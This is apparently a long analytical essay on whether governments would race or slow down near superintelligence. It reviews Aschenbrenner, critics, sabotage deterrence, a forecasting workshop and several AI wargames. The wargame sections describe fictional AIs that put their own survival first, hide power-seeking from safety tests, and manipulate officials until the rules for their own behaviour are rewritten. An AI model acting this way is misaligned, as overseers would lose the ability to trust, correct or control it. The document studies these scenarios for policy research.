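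A government that follows the advice to build a large lead before slowing down has to race first. Until it slows down, its rivals, and perhaps its own staff, can't distinguish it from a government that intends to race to the end. The resulting pause could also be short, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where a two-month lead allowed a pause of about two months.

Starting the intelligence explosion earlier is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If treaties, institutions and competent officials take years to put in place, an earlier start leaves less time for that work. Starting earlier would be worthwhile only if a gentler peak helped officials more than the lost preparation time hurt them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't compare the two.

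Their main argument supports a limited conclusion about the choice between stopping and continuing. Officials with too little time are more likely to make a serious mistake, but they could stop a safe system as easily as continue with a dangerous one. However, stopping requires someone to order it and others to agree. If the government is too slow to decide anything, the company will probably carry on at full speed, because continuing usually needs no new decision.

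### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. He published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on 4 June 2024, ten months before AI 2027. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage and that China could still build it first. In *IV. The Project*, he expects some form of government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027 or 2028, because he finds it absurd that the United States would leave such a weapon to a startup.

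He calls this a claim about what will happen, whether or not it is good, and supports it with two episodes in which the government was late and clumsy and then acted on an enormous scale. In late February 2020, hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb followed the same pattern more slowly. Einstein's letter to the President in 1939 led to a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. In March 1941, the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began that December.

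Aschenbrenner lists events that might make officials take AI seriously. AI agents could start to automate software engineering and other office work, or someone could demonstrate that AI can help novices make biological weapons or can hack critical systems on its own. He thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI laboratories is fairly likely to be a major part of what finally convinces them. In his scenario, people in the Pentagon and Congress begin to ask around 2026 or 2027 whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

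He doesn't expect the government to turn AI researchers into soldiers. It might work with the AI laboratories as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. In his scenario, the laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

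He wants the government in charge partly for security reasons. He thinks no private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, so a private laboratory would in effect be building superintelligence for the Chinese government too. He also thinks no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is his most relevant to the choice between racing and slowing down. He argues that competition could push all the companies to race through the intelligence explosion, including those that would rather be careful. If they merged, they could use some of America's lead to work on safety. He then imagines a case in which the alignment measurements look ambiguous and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model weights and is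 racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. OpenBrain's committee faces almost the same problem in AI 2027.

He doesn't say what the project should do. He argues only that a government chain of command would treat the decision more seriously than a startup would, and he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. He expects Washington to race for a clear lead, which would give it room to deal with the dangers, but he doesn't say how much of that lead it would use.

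### Objections to the racing case

Some early criticism was about dates. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claims that AGI was imminent depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. This kind of objection could push back the forecast date of the government project, but it doesn't address the reasoning about how officials would react once they believed AGI was close.

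Aschenbrenner's two examples, the atomic bomb and Covid, both support his claim that a sleepy government can suddenly do something drastic, but they point to different choices. The government built the bomb as fast as it could, whereas it responded to Covid by shutting down much of ordinary life to stop the virus from spreading. One difference is that a country gains an advantage by being first to build a bomb, but not by being first to have an epidemic. Officials would therefore tend to race if they saw advanced AI as a weapon, and would have more reason to stop it if they saw it as something that escapes control. Most of Aschenbrenner's triggers concern weapons, hacking and spies, so it is not surprising that his officials think of the bomb. A public failure of alignment might remind them of Covid instead.

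*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on securitisation theory, which holds that political actors partly construct what counts as a security threat. The essay argues that Aschenbrenner's account strongly favours national security, much like the narratives under which great powers have failed to deal with existential threats. It also argues that he doesn't adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. On this view, his prediction could help bring about the race it describes, because officials who believe a race is inevitable have little reason to negotiate.

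Aschenbrenner partly addresses cooperation. He proposes that democracies pool their efforts, as Churchill and Roosevelt did in a secret wartime pact on nuclear weapons. He would also offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise that America won't use superintelligence offensively against them, if they give up their own superintelligence projects. But they would have to stop while America continues, and he doesn't answer the complaint about a pause. He claims to be describing the future, but if he predicts that officials will race, he should explain why they would reject the main alternative.

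AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* accepts that superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage, but argues that this is a reason not to race for it. If superintelligence would let America overpower its rivals, China would rationally treat an American project as a threat to its existence and might act before the project succeeded. The article calls this the Manhattan Trap. It also argues that a race increases the risk that people will lose control of the AI, and that superintelligence might undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

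In his case for government control, Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, laws and customs that have restrained the American military for centuries, and mentions generals who refuse illegal orders. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators have so far needed other people to run the state and suppress uprisings, and that an automated army loyal to one leader would remove this need. Aschenbrenner gives a good argument against letting a company's chief executive control superintelligence, but he doesn't show that the old restraints would still hold once the government project succeeded. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to settle in advance what an AI should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the Constitution. This would help if the developers could also make the AI comply.

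### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They agree with much of Aschenbrenner's account, and argue that if AI sped up its own development even tenfold, it could make a decade of progress in a year, perhaps too fast for people to oversee. But they disagree with him about what rivals would do in the meantime.

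"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that sees another making a bid for dominance will sabotage the attempt, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacentres, and that a government that expects this won't make the bid. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Governments would still use AI to strengthen their economies and armies, and would try to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they would avoid an all-out attempt at superintelligence. The paper predicts this restraint even without a treaty, and even if neither side trusts the other or worries about misalignment.

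The rival's side of this can be put as a rough condition. An attack makes sense to the rival if

s × q × L > K

Here q is the chance that the project will give its owner dominance if nobody interferes, and L is what the rival would lose in that case. The variable s is the chance that an attack would stop the project, and K is what the rival would lose by attacking, including from retaliation.

Timing is the main difficulty. Early on, q is small, so few governments would risk a war. Later, q is large, but s may have fallen because the leader has had time to protect its datacentres and copy its weights elsewhere. At a progress multiplier of 50, the leader makes about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in a month, so a month-old report describes a much weaker system than the leader now has. Deterrence works only if there is a period when the danger is already clear and an attack would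 still succeed, and if both governments know when it is. A rival that wrongly thinks this period has begun might bomb an ordinary commercial datacentre.

Neither requirement is met in AI 2027. American cyberattacks do DeepCent little immediate harm, and Beijing loses its last spy at OpenBrain a month before the company builds Agent-4, when Beijing most needs to know what is happening there. These events are invented and could have gone differently, but neither is especially far-fetched.

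Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that sabotage is relatively easy. If a covert cyberattack could ruin a training run, the cost K would be low and an attack might be worthwhile even while q was small. That makes the threat more credible, but a government that expects attacks on its datacentres can move them underground or disconnect them from the internet instead of giving up the project. In AI 2027, sabotage leads to a military buildup around Taiwan, and neither side slows down. Deterrence seems more likely to work while datacentres are large, visible and few, and while both sides have good spies. Plan A tries to create some of these conditions by making new datacentres easy for the other side to destroy.

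### A forecast of who would be in charge

Aschenbrenner is nearly certain that the US government will run the decisive project. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney reviewed earlier predictions. At the time, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at 13 percent. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suspected that both estimates relied too much on intuition and too little on structured methods, so they ran a workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

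Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of AI companies. Each participant first made private estimates, then saw everyone else's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms. The participants gave final answers after the organisers showed them historical data and held a discussion. The method doesn't require participants to agree, which is useful here because agreement might only reflect group pressure.

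The forecast concerns a milestone called AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading teams of algorithm researchers ten times faster. In the test Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe, some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges who didn't know which was which would compare the results. The milestone doesn't count growth in computing power, so it corresponds closely to a progress multiplier of 10. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that multiplier in June 2027, two months before the White House recognises the intelligence explosion.

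A project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop development and acquires the finished model. A project would still count as private if the President received daily reports on a training run and could halt it for safety reasons, but never acquired the model. It would also count as private if the law required the developer to hand over a copy of the model but the developer made its own decisions about training. By this standard, OpenBrain is still private when it reaches AIR-10, since officials don't join the Oversight Committee until October.

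Participants gave an average probability of 34 percent that the government would lead the project, assuming that someone in the United States builds AIR-10 by the end of 2035. Forecasters averaged 28 percent and experts averaged 40 percent. The ranges participants gave ran, on average, from 11 to 61 percent.

The forecasters thought that if the government led the project, it would probably work with companies instead of seizing them. They gave a 14 percent chance to a consortium of several laboratories and 9 percent to a contract with a single company, which together make up about two-thirds of the total chance of government leadership. They gave 4 percent each to a government laboratory and to nationalisation halfway through the project, and 3 percent to legally compelling a company. If the government did lead, they gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would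 control the project. Multiplying this average by the average chance of government leadership gives a chance of about 16 percent that the first AIR-10 comes from a project under military or intelligence control.

Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before officials could organise a project. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. One participant expected AIR-10 not to attract much attention, which is what happens in AI 2027. Three gave national security as a reason to expect a government project, especially if China seemed close to overtaking America. One of them noted that in 2024 a congressional commission on China had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

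### What the historical base rates add

Before the final estimates, the organisers showed participants how often the American government had led comparable projects. Their dataset covers 35 innovations in five overlapping categories.

| Kind of project | Share the government led | Why it might resemble advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | AI may need more money than companies can raise |
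| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | the payoff is large but uncertain |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | AI has both beneficial and harmful uses |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | AI will affect many industries and be profitable |
| Historically significant AI models | 23% | future AI may continue to come from companies |

The answer depends heavily on which kind of project advanced AI most resembles. Comparing it to a giant construction programme gives a figure more than three times as high as comparing it to earlier AI models. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's statistical tool gives 59 percent, with a range of 21 to 88 percent, when every category has equal weight.

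Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of this data, but they still ended far below 59 percent. Their reasons for staying below it are fairly good. AI companies already have the talent and are spending their own money, whereas nobody was offering to build an atomic bomb privately in 1941. One participant also noted that the government had led fewer technological projects since the Cold War. But most participants barely changed their minds, and differences in their first estimates explained about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. The 34 percent is therefore best read as a slightly adjusted average of eleven people's prior opinions.

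The forecast is still evidence against Aschenbrenner's confidence. His definition of AGI is close to AIR-10, and even the policy experts, who know the government best, thought a government-led project less likely than not. But the study covers only the first AIR-10. If Washington took over a year later, with a much stronger system in development, Aschenbrenner would be roughly right, but the project would still count as private in the forecast. Several participants thought the government might care more about a later milestone like this.

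### Why government control does not settle the pace

Anderson-Samways and Delaney define leadership partly by the power to start and stop development, but they don't ask how the government would use that power. The question also assumes that someone in the United States succeeds by 2035, so the forecast wouldn't cover a government's decision to stop all such work until 2040. Because the historical data includes only technologies that people built, it can show how often the government led the work, but not how often the government took charge of a technology and then decided not to build it.

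To get from the forecast to the chance of a race, one would need two more numbers:

P(race) = 0.34 × P(race | government-led) + 0.66 × P(race | private)

Suppose private projects race 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of racing is then about 83 percent if government projects race 90 percent of the time, and about 63 percent if they race 30 percent of the time. Neither the workshop nor the scenarios provide estimates of how often private or government projects would race. In AI 2027, the government gains control and eventually races, while in Plan A it uses its control to slow down.

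Government control and racing could still go together, because the same event might cause both. Workshop participants' most common reason for expecting a government-led project was national security, especially competition with China, although only three gave it. Five of the eleven participants thought legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. A president who takes charge for that reason will probably want to go faster. One who takes charge because an AI system deceived its developers would have much more reason to slow down. The event that leads the government to intervene is therefore probably a better guide to the project's pace than its legal form is.

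Taking control also makes it easier for the government to slow down, because a single project has no domestic competitor that would gain from the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a single project could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but warn that it also increases the risk that a few people seize power. And if AI Frontiers is right about how China would see an American national project, the merger could also persuade China to speed up or attack.

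*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control, but treats the pace of development as undecided. It recommends that the project continually assess whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and that it keep the ability to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests it is not. Keeping that ability would take some effort, because officials who had asked Congress for trillions of dollars to beat China would find it awkward to report a year later that the project should wait.

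The recommendations also include strict rules for reporting to senior officials, both at regular intervals and after certain events. Under such rules, the White House in AI 2027 could have received the September memo weeks before it appeared in a newspaper.

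## Role-play games with governments, companies and AIs

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about how China would respond to an American project, but nobody playing China challenges their predictions. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, all the players advise the American government. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and an older game, *Intelligence Rising*, also have players for China and for the companies, so people with different goals respond to the president's decisions.

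### How the AI Futures Project's exercise works

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen participants. Two others played the US President and his Chief of Staff, and another played the whole AI safety community. The project's games also have roles for the Chinese government, the leading AI companies and Europe.

A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guides the game. Each 30-minute round represents a few months, during which AI improves at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts. Players pursue their characters' goals, using what they know from fields such as AI and national security. If a round represents three months, the player acting as President has half an hour to deal with about six years of ordinary algorithmic progress at the speed OpenBrain reaches in August 2027. This reproduces the time shortage that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse, though a real president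 would also have agencies working on the problem between meetings.

The person playing the AI doesn't choose its goals. Adler rolled dice and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. In another of the project's games, the AI's player drew from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Adler and the AI 2027 team think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and the dice represent that uncertainty. The dice also keep the player from deciding how dangerous the AI is, although somebody still has to choose how many of the possible rolls give it bad goals.

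Because dice affect the outcome, a president can win after a reckless choice or lose after a careful one, so the ending of a single game is weak evidence of whether the choice was wise. If racing ended well in half of all games and pausing in three-quarters, a designer would need nearly sixty games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

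The AI Futures Project had run about 25 games by the time it finished AI 2027, but it doesn't appear to have published a tally of how they ended. The closest substitute is Kokotajlo's recollection that players wanted a deal in probably a majority of games, but he doesn't say how often they got one.

The person playing the AI is also a weak stand-in for a superintelligence. Adler expected all his plans to be worse than a real superintelligence's, which should make late rounds too easy for the humans. A player in a later game suspected the opposite error, that real AIs might be less persuasive than the ones in the exercises.

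### A worried Washington and a worried Beijing

That player had taken part in two of the project's games, with nearly opposite casting. In the first, which resembled the Plan A scenario, the American executive was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

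In the second game, China's government was the competent and worried one. It considered both American dominance in AI and the risk that AI would destroy humanity unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to leverage. If talks fail while America is ahead, America probably wins the race and accepts some risk that AI takes over. China probably loses, so it will take almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. China has no comparable threat when it proposes a pause. In the second game, it couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. Even if China is ahead on safety and puts everything into closing the gap in computing power, it can still have little that a complacent leader in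 the race wants.

The bargain can be written down. Let p be America's chance of beating China if humans stay in control, and r the risk, as American leaders see it, that AI takes over during a race. If a pause removes that risk and both sides keep their promises, America should accept one that guarantees it a share s of the future when

s > (1 − r) × p

With p at 90 percent and r at 5 percent, America would want a deal to give it more than about 86 percent of the future. If its leaders thought the risk was 50 percent, they would accept anything above 45 percent. A Chinese government that also put the risk at 50 percent would expect only 5 percent from racing, so it should be willing to leave America with as much as 95 percent. On these numbers, a deal is possible even if Washington is complacent, but only if China accepts American dominance, which the instructions for China's role ruled out.

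The first game can't show whether a president would choose to pause, because that choice was settled when the roles were cast. It does give some evidence that, after a pause, China would be a smaller obstacle than Friedman expects in his criticism of Plan A. In the game, China was glad to get almost any share, but someone playing China's government can give up the country's ambitions more easily than its real leaders could.

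The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, or three rounds if each represented three months. Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively, and the organisers would like to see it try for a deal earlier. The defeat fits AI 2027, where China twice asks Washington for an agreement without success, but a single defeat from a late start doesn't show that a worried China is helpless.

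### What the AIs did in the second game

The AI in the second game wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests did not detect its desire for power, because they were designed mainly to catch outrageous behaviour that the AI would have avoided anyway. The American government therefore had no evidence of misalignment like the September memo in AI 2027 when it considered China's proposals. Officials may find it harder to respond to a misaligned AI with some ethical limits than to Agent-4, because there is less evidence of its misalignment to find.

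The AIs gained much of their influence by giving advice. Once they were capable enough, everyone who mattered had to use AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs exploited every conflict between humans. People under their influence could then rewrite the document setting out how an AI should behave, so that it reflected the AI's own values. The game suggests that officials could lose the ability to trust the evidence before they decide, whereas in AI 2027 the Oversight Committee loses it only after voting to continue.

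Formal authority over the AI also mattered less than access to it. During a power struggle inside one American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. If a committee can't enforce its vote on the people who control the computers, those people may make the decision instead.

At one point in the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed datacentres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, immediately became more valuable. If Taiwan had been adding 3 percent to the world's stock each month and the strikes destroyed two-thirds of that stock, the same monthly output would have equalled 9 percent of what was left. So sabotage might slow the leader for a while but also give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan, a risk that is easy to miss when arguing for deterrence.

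*AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how organisers from the animal welfare movement adapted the same exercise for a game about the future of animals. They ran the original once to learn how it worked, then wrote a new starting scenario and cut the game to four rounds over three hours. They picked players for their potential influence on the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise. The players agreed on a pause, but it soon collapsed. China stockpiled food to prepare for war, and by the last turn a world war looked likely.

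One participant found it striking that both runs of the adapted game ended in escalation between the United States and China, with animal welfare pushed aside. The players had come to discuss animals, so an interest in great-power rivalry can't easily explain the result. The game's design might, because the organisers built on an exercise about a race and wrote the opening themselves.

### How Intelligence Rising works

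*Intelligence Rising* began as free-form role-play at Cambridge and Oxford. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge describes early games in which players could do whatever they liked. Each turn stood for two years, and an expert facilitator narrated the results. Play usually continued until someone built "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. The designers later added fixed powers, resources and research paths, which made games more consistent and easier to run.

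The structured version usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher says a game takes four to five hours and that attempts to shorten it don't really work. An abbreviated version takes about three hours.

In the game described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, each team chooses two policy actions per turn, which it can describe in its own words, and divides its research effort among possible projects. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own choices secret. The facilitator then works out all the results together, based partly on scores for budget, diplomatic influence, military strength and cyber power. Research follows a four-level technology tree, and new AI products create problems that the players can try to fix.

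When a team builds radically transformative AI, it rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Several teams often build it in the last turn, each rolling separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome. If each team had a 70 percent chance of building a safe system, two teams would both succeed 49 percent of the time, and three teams would all succeed 34 percent of the time. Even if a government made sure its own company was careful, the outcome would still depend on the other company's roll.

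A two-year turn in *Intelligence Rising* is far too long to show the decision that AI 2027 depicts, because everything in that scenario from the theft of Agent-2 to the creation of superintelligence would fit inside one turn. The game is more informative about the years before the decision, when governments either build trust, expertise and military power or fail to.

### Who played, and what the facilitators remembered

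The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which includes many people who work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, among them seven think tanks or NGOs, seven university courses, six student groups and four AI companies. Government departments are not a listed category, although three games are listed under "other". So most of the players who decided what the US or Chinese government would do had probably never worked in government.

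The players knew more than most people about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this knowledge makes the games more realistic. It probably makes the companies' research plans more realistic, but real ministers would know less about AI than these players and more about what their party, army and voters will accept.

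Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, led the effort to collect the facilitators' lessons. He and the three facilitators agreed on the questions, and he gave each facilitator a document to remind them of their own games. The facilitators first listed their answers separately. In a joint session, they then sorted the answers into groups on a virtual board of sticky notes and discussed what the groups had in common.

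The facilitators first listed their answers separately, which should have stopped one person's opinion from dominating at the start. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent reports. They also completed a written form for only 17 of the 43 games. The study mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "in most games" or "quite a few", and the facilitators may remember striking endings as more common than they were.

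The last of these games took place more than two years ago, when players had to imagine AI systems that could do much of the work of AI research. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, to unsettle the players, and later found that the faster pace was more accurate. The game was less accurate about companies. It centres on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the facilitators acknowledge that startups went on to build many of the best systems.

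### Racing and last-minute deals

The facilitators found that when all research was public, the technology companies almost always raced each other. The companies talked to governments about safety and then neglected it, or tried to get the governments to pay for it. In most games, the United States and China also competed through their companies by funding them, backing them or buying from them. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly, which usually required some form of nationalisation.

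These rules make it less surprising that the companies always refused to delay deployment over safety. A team that builds the most advanced AI is normally playing the last turn. If it waits, its rival may finish first, and the session may end before the team benefits from a safer system. The game also doesn't seem to produce anything like OpenBrain's memo about Agent-4, so teams have to give up winning because of a general risk. That would be hard for a real company too, but it would still exist the following year and could benefit from having waited.

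Games went much better when players paused earlier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games often avoided catastrophe when players stopped before reaching the most advanced systems and used the time to check that AI was safe, though they add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. The contrast suggests that a government that wants to slow down should settle on a pause before anyone has a finished system to deploy.

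In quite a few of these games, the side losing the race tried to stop the leader from completing or deploying its AI, sometimes by military force. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that fear of sabotage will hold the leader back, but in these games the leader carried on and the rival attacked. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because players lose nothing real in a simulated war. Still, it fits the worry that a leader will underestimate how desperate its rival has become.

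The facilitators concluded that if one country's AI comes to dominate, a promise to let the losing side keep its independence is critical. Without one, the losing government tends to see deployment as a threat to its existence. The facilitators think making the promise credible would take unprecedented cooperation on secret technology. Over the years, all three facilitators grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy.

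Negotiations in the last turns usually failed. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or to build advanced AI together, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it was complying. The more work players had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway.

This makes the fear of cheating in Kokotajlo's games look justified. But cheating is easier under the rule than it would be in reality. A player only has to tell the facilitator, whereas a real government would need many engineers and officials to keep the secret for months. The private question may also give some players the idea of cheating.

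### Late governments and the events that changed their course

In most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were trying to automate large parts of the economy. Governments that acted strongly on safety early in a game sometimes shifted their attention to other issues in later turns.

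The game's design made late government action likely, though. Its designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, because they had seen regulators fall behind on cars and social media. A government team also gets only two policy actions for every two years of game time. The game therefore shows what happens if governments are slow, but it isn't evidence that they will be. The players' decision to spend their two actions on earlier problems is more informative, because they could have chosen differently.

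The rules also affect who makes the final decision. When an American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. American governments therefore form partnerships with companies more often than they nationalise them, and the companies often keep the final say over deploying the most advanced AI. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use in AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario, very rarely comes up. The facilitators think companies have become too powerful by then for a government to use it against them.

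Several kinds of event repeatedly changed the players' course:

- **Elections.** The United States votes every two turns, and a dice roll that reflects conditions in the game decides the winner. Presidents often used their actions to win votes. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and broke agreements.
- **Theft.** Spies or hackers stole model weights or research secrets in a great many games. Victims often found out only near the end, after planning for a lead they no longer had.
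- **Taiwan.** In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. This set American companies back but didn't stop AI development.

The effect of elections is the hardest of these to interpret. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But the players decide what a Republican president does, and their portrayals varied a lot. Also, 21 of the 43 games were in Britain and only seven were in America. The safer conclusion is that an agreement that depends on one president's goodwill may not outlast his presidency, whichever party he belongs to.

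The results for China have the same weakness. Players played the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and more consistent, but most of them came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Their version of China resembles the cautious government that the AI Futures Project wrote into its second variant, though the players arrived at it by themselves.

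### How far each design steers its players

The two designs give players different amounts of freedom and put the uncertainty in different places.

| | AI Futures Project's exercise | *Intelligence Rising* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | About a dozen in Adler's game, in individual roles | Usually 8 to 12, in teams |
| Time | A 30-minute round stands for a few months | A turn stands for two years |
| AI progress | Follows AI 2027's forecast | Depends on the teams' research choices |
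| The AI | A player with goals drawn by chance | A technology that may turn out unsafe |
| Settling outcomes | Mainly the facilitator's judgment | The facilitator's judgment, scores and dice |

Both sets of games draw heavily on people who already take AI risk seriously. Groups for *Intelligence Rising* came largely through word of mouth, and the AI Futures Project has invited interested readers to join its games. These players would probably recognise an intelligence explosion sooner than most officials, so the games may understate how long a government would take to notice one. It is less clear that the games overstate how cautious a government would be, since the same sort of people repeatedly deployed unsafe AI in *Intelligence Rising*.

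For anyone studying the government's decision, the most important difference between the two games is probably that the AI Futures exercise has an AI player. The AI can advise the President, mislead its developers and play governments off against each other. *Intelligence Rising* has no AI player and settles the AI's safety with a dice roll near the end, so the AI can't influence the officials deciding what to do about it. The game's results concern competition between humans, and they look bad even without a scheming AI.

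*Intelligence Rising* gives its facilitator less discretion, because players get two actions a turn and a set of scores that show roughly what they can do. In the AI Futures exercise, more depends on what the person running the game finds plausible. That person comes from the team that wrote AI 2027, which could help explain why Kokotajlo finds events in the exercises so similar to the scenarios. The exercises informed AI 2027 and now follow its pace.

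*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a game with even looser rules. In The Endgame, which the designer had played, about 40 people acted as companies, investors, governments, the public and the AI. Only the game master's discretion limited what they could do in a turn, and players couldn't tell what he would allow. The United States and China went to war early on. The essay recommends limiting players' resources and including more than two countries, because a game with only two rival states may presuppose conflict between them.

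One commenter who had played both The Endgame (an hour and a half) and an AI Futures exercise (more than six hours) thought they had learned about as much from each. In both, the commenter wanted accurate responses to players' inventive strategies but got quick judgments from a game master short of time. This matters most for unusual moves, such as an early Chinese offer or a new way to verify a pause, because written rules may not cover them and a hurried facilitator will tend to rely on what they already expect to happen.

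Adding countries may not help much by itself. The Endgame once included the European Union, but the players representing it found little to do. In early games of *Intelligence Rising*, teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed its developers also hardly changed the outcome. To test whether allies could restrain Washington, a designer would have to give them something Washington needs, such as control over part of the chip supply chain, and let their players decide whether to use it.

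## Exercises with a simulated National Security Council

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play American officials who must agree on advice for the President about an AI crisis. The exercises have no rival teams, so they reveal little about how China or a company would respond. They are better at showing what officials would want to know before deciding and what they would disagree about.

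### A two-hour meeting of the President's advisers

Participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a format in which an expert briefs ten to sixteen participants on a crisis and answers their questions. The participants discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider options their staffs have supposedly prepared, and recommend one to the President. In a second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, and they repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first response.

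The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven puts the total for the first 52 runs at more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per run. Participants represent the interests of their assigned posts but aren't bound by them. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little.

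RAND uses crises because it expects them to shape American policy. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to address mainly in advance, so policy will more likely develop in response to particular incidents. Notetakers record which judgments the participants' advice depended on, and which capabilities and prewritten plans they wished they had. The participants' disagreements are probably more informative than their lists of what was missing, because people who are asked what they lack will name something in almost any crisis.

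Smith and colleagues also give the backgrounds of the participants in each of the four runs of their scenario, Robot Insurgency.

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

RAND counts 17 of the 50 participants as current or former officials. Eleven of them were in the fourth run, the only one in which the whole group had government experience. In the third run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts.

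The officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce Departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. They know far more about government than most players of *Intelligence Rising*. But RAND first looked for people whose offices worked on AI policy and also invited officials who had shown an interest in it, whereas a real committee would probably include some secretaries who had given it little thought.

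### Two Moonshots: a Chinese deadline and an American claim

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks the government for direct support.

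Participants had to judge two technical claims they couldn't verify. China's claim was a target for the future. A spy might learn the budget and deadline, but even Chinese leaders wouldn't know whether the deadline was realistic. The American claim was about a system that already existed, so officials could test it if they had the expertise and agreed on what counts as AGI.

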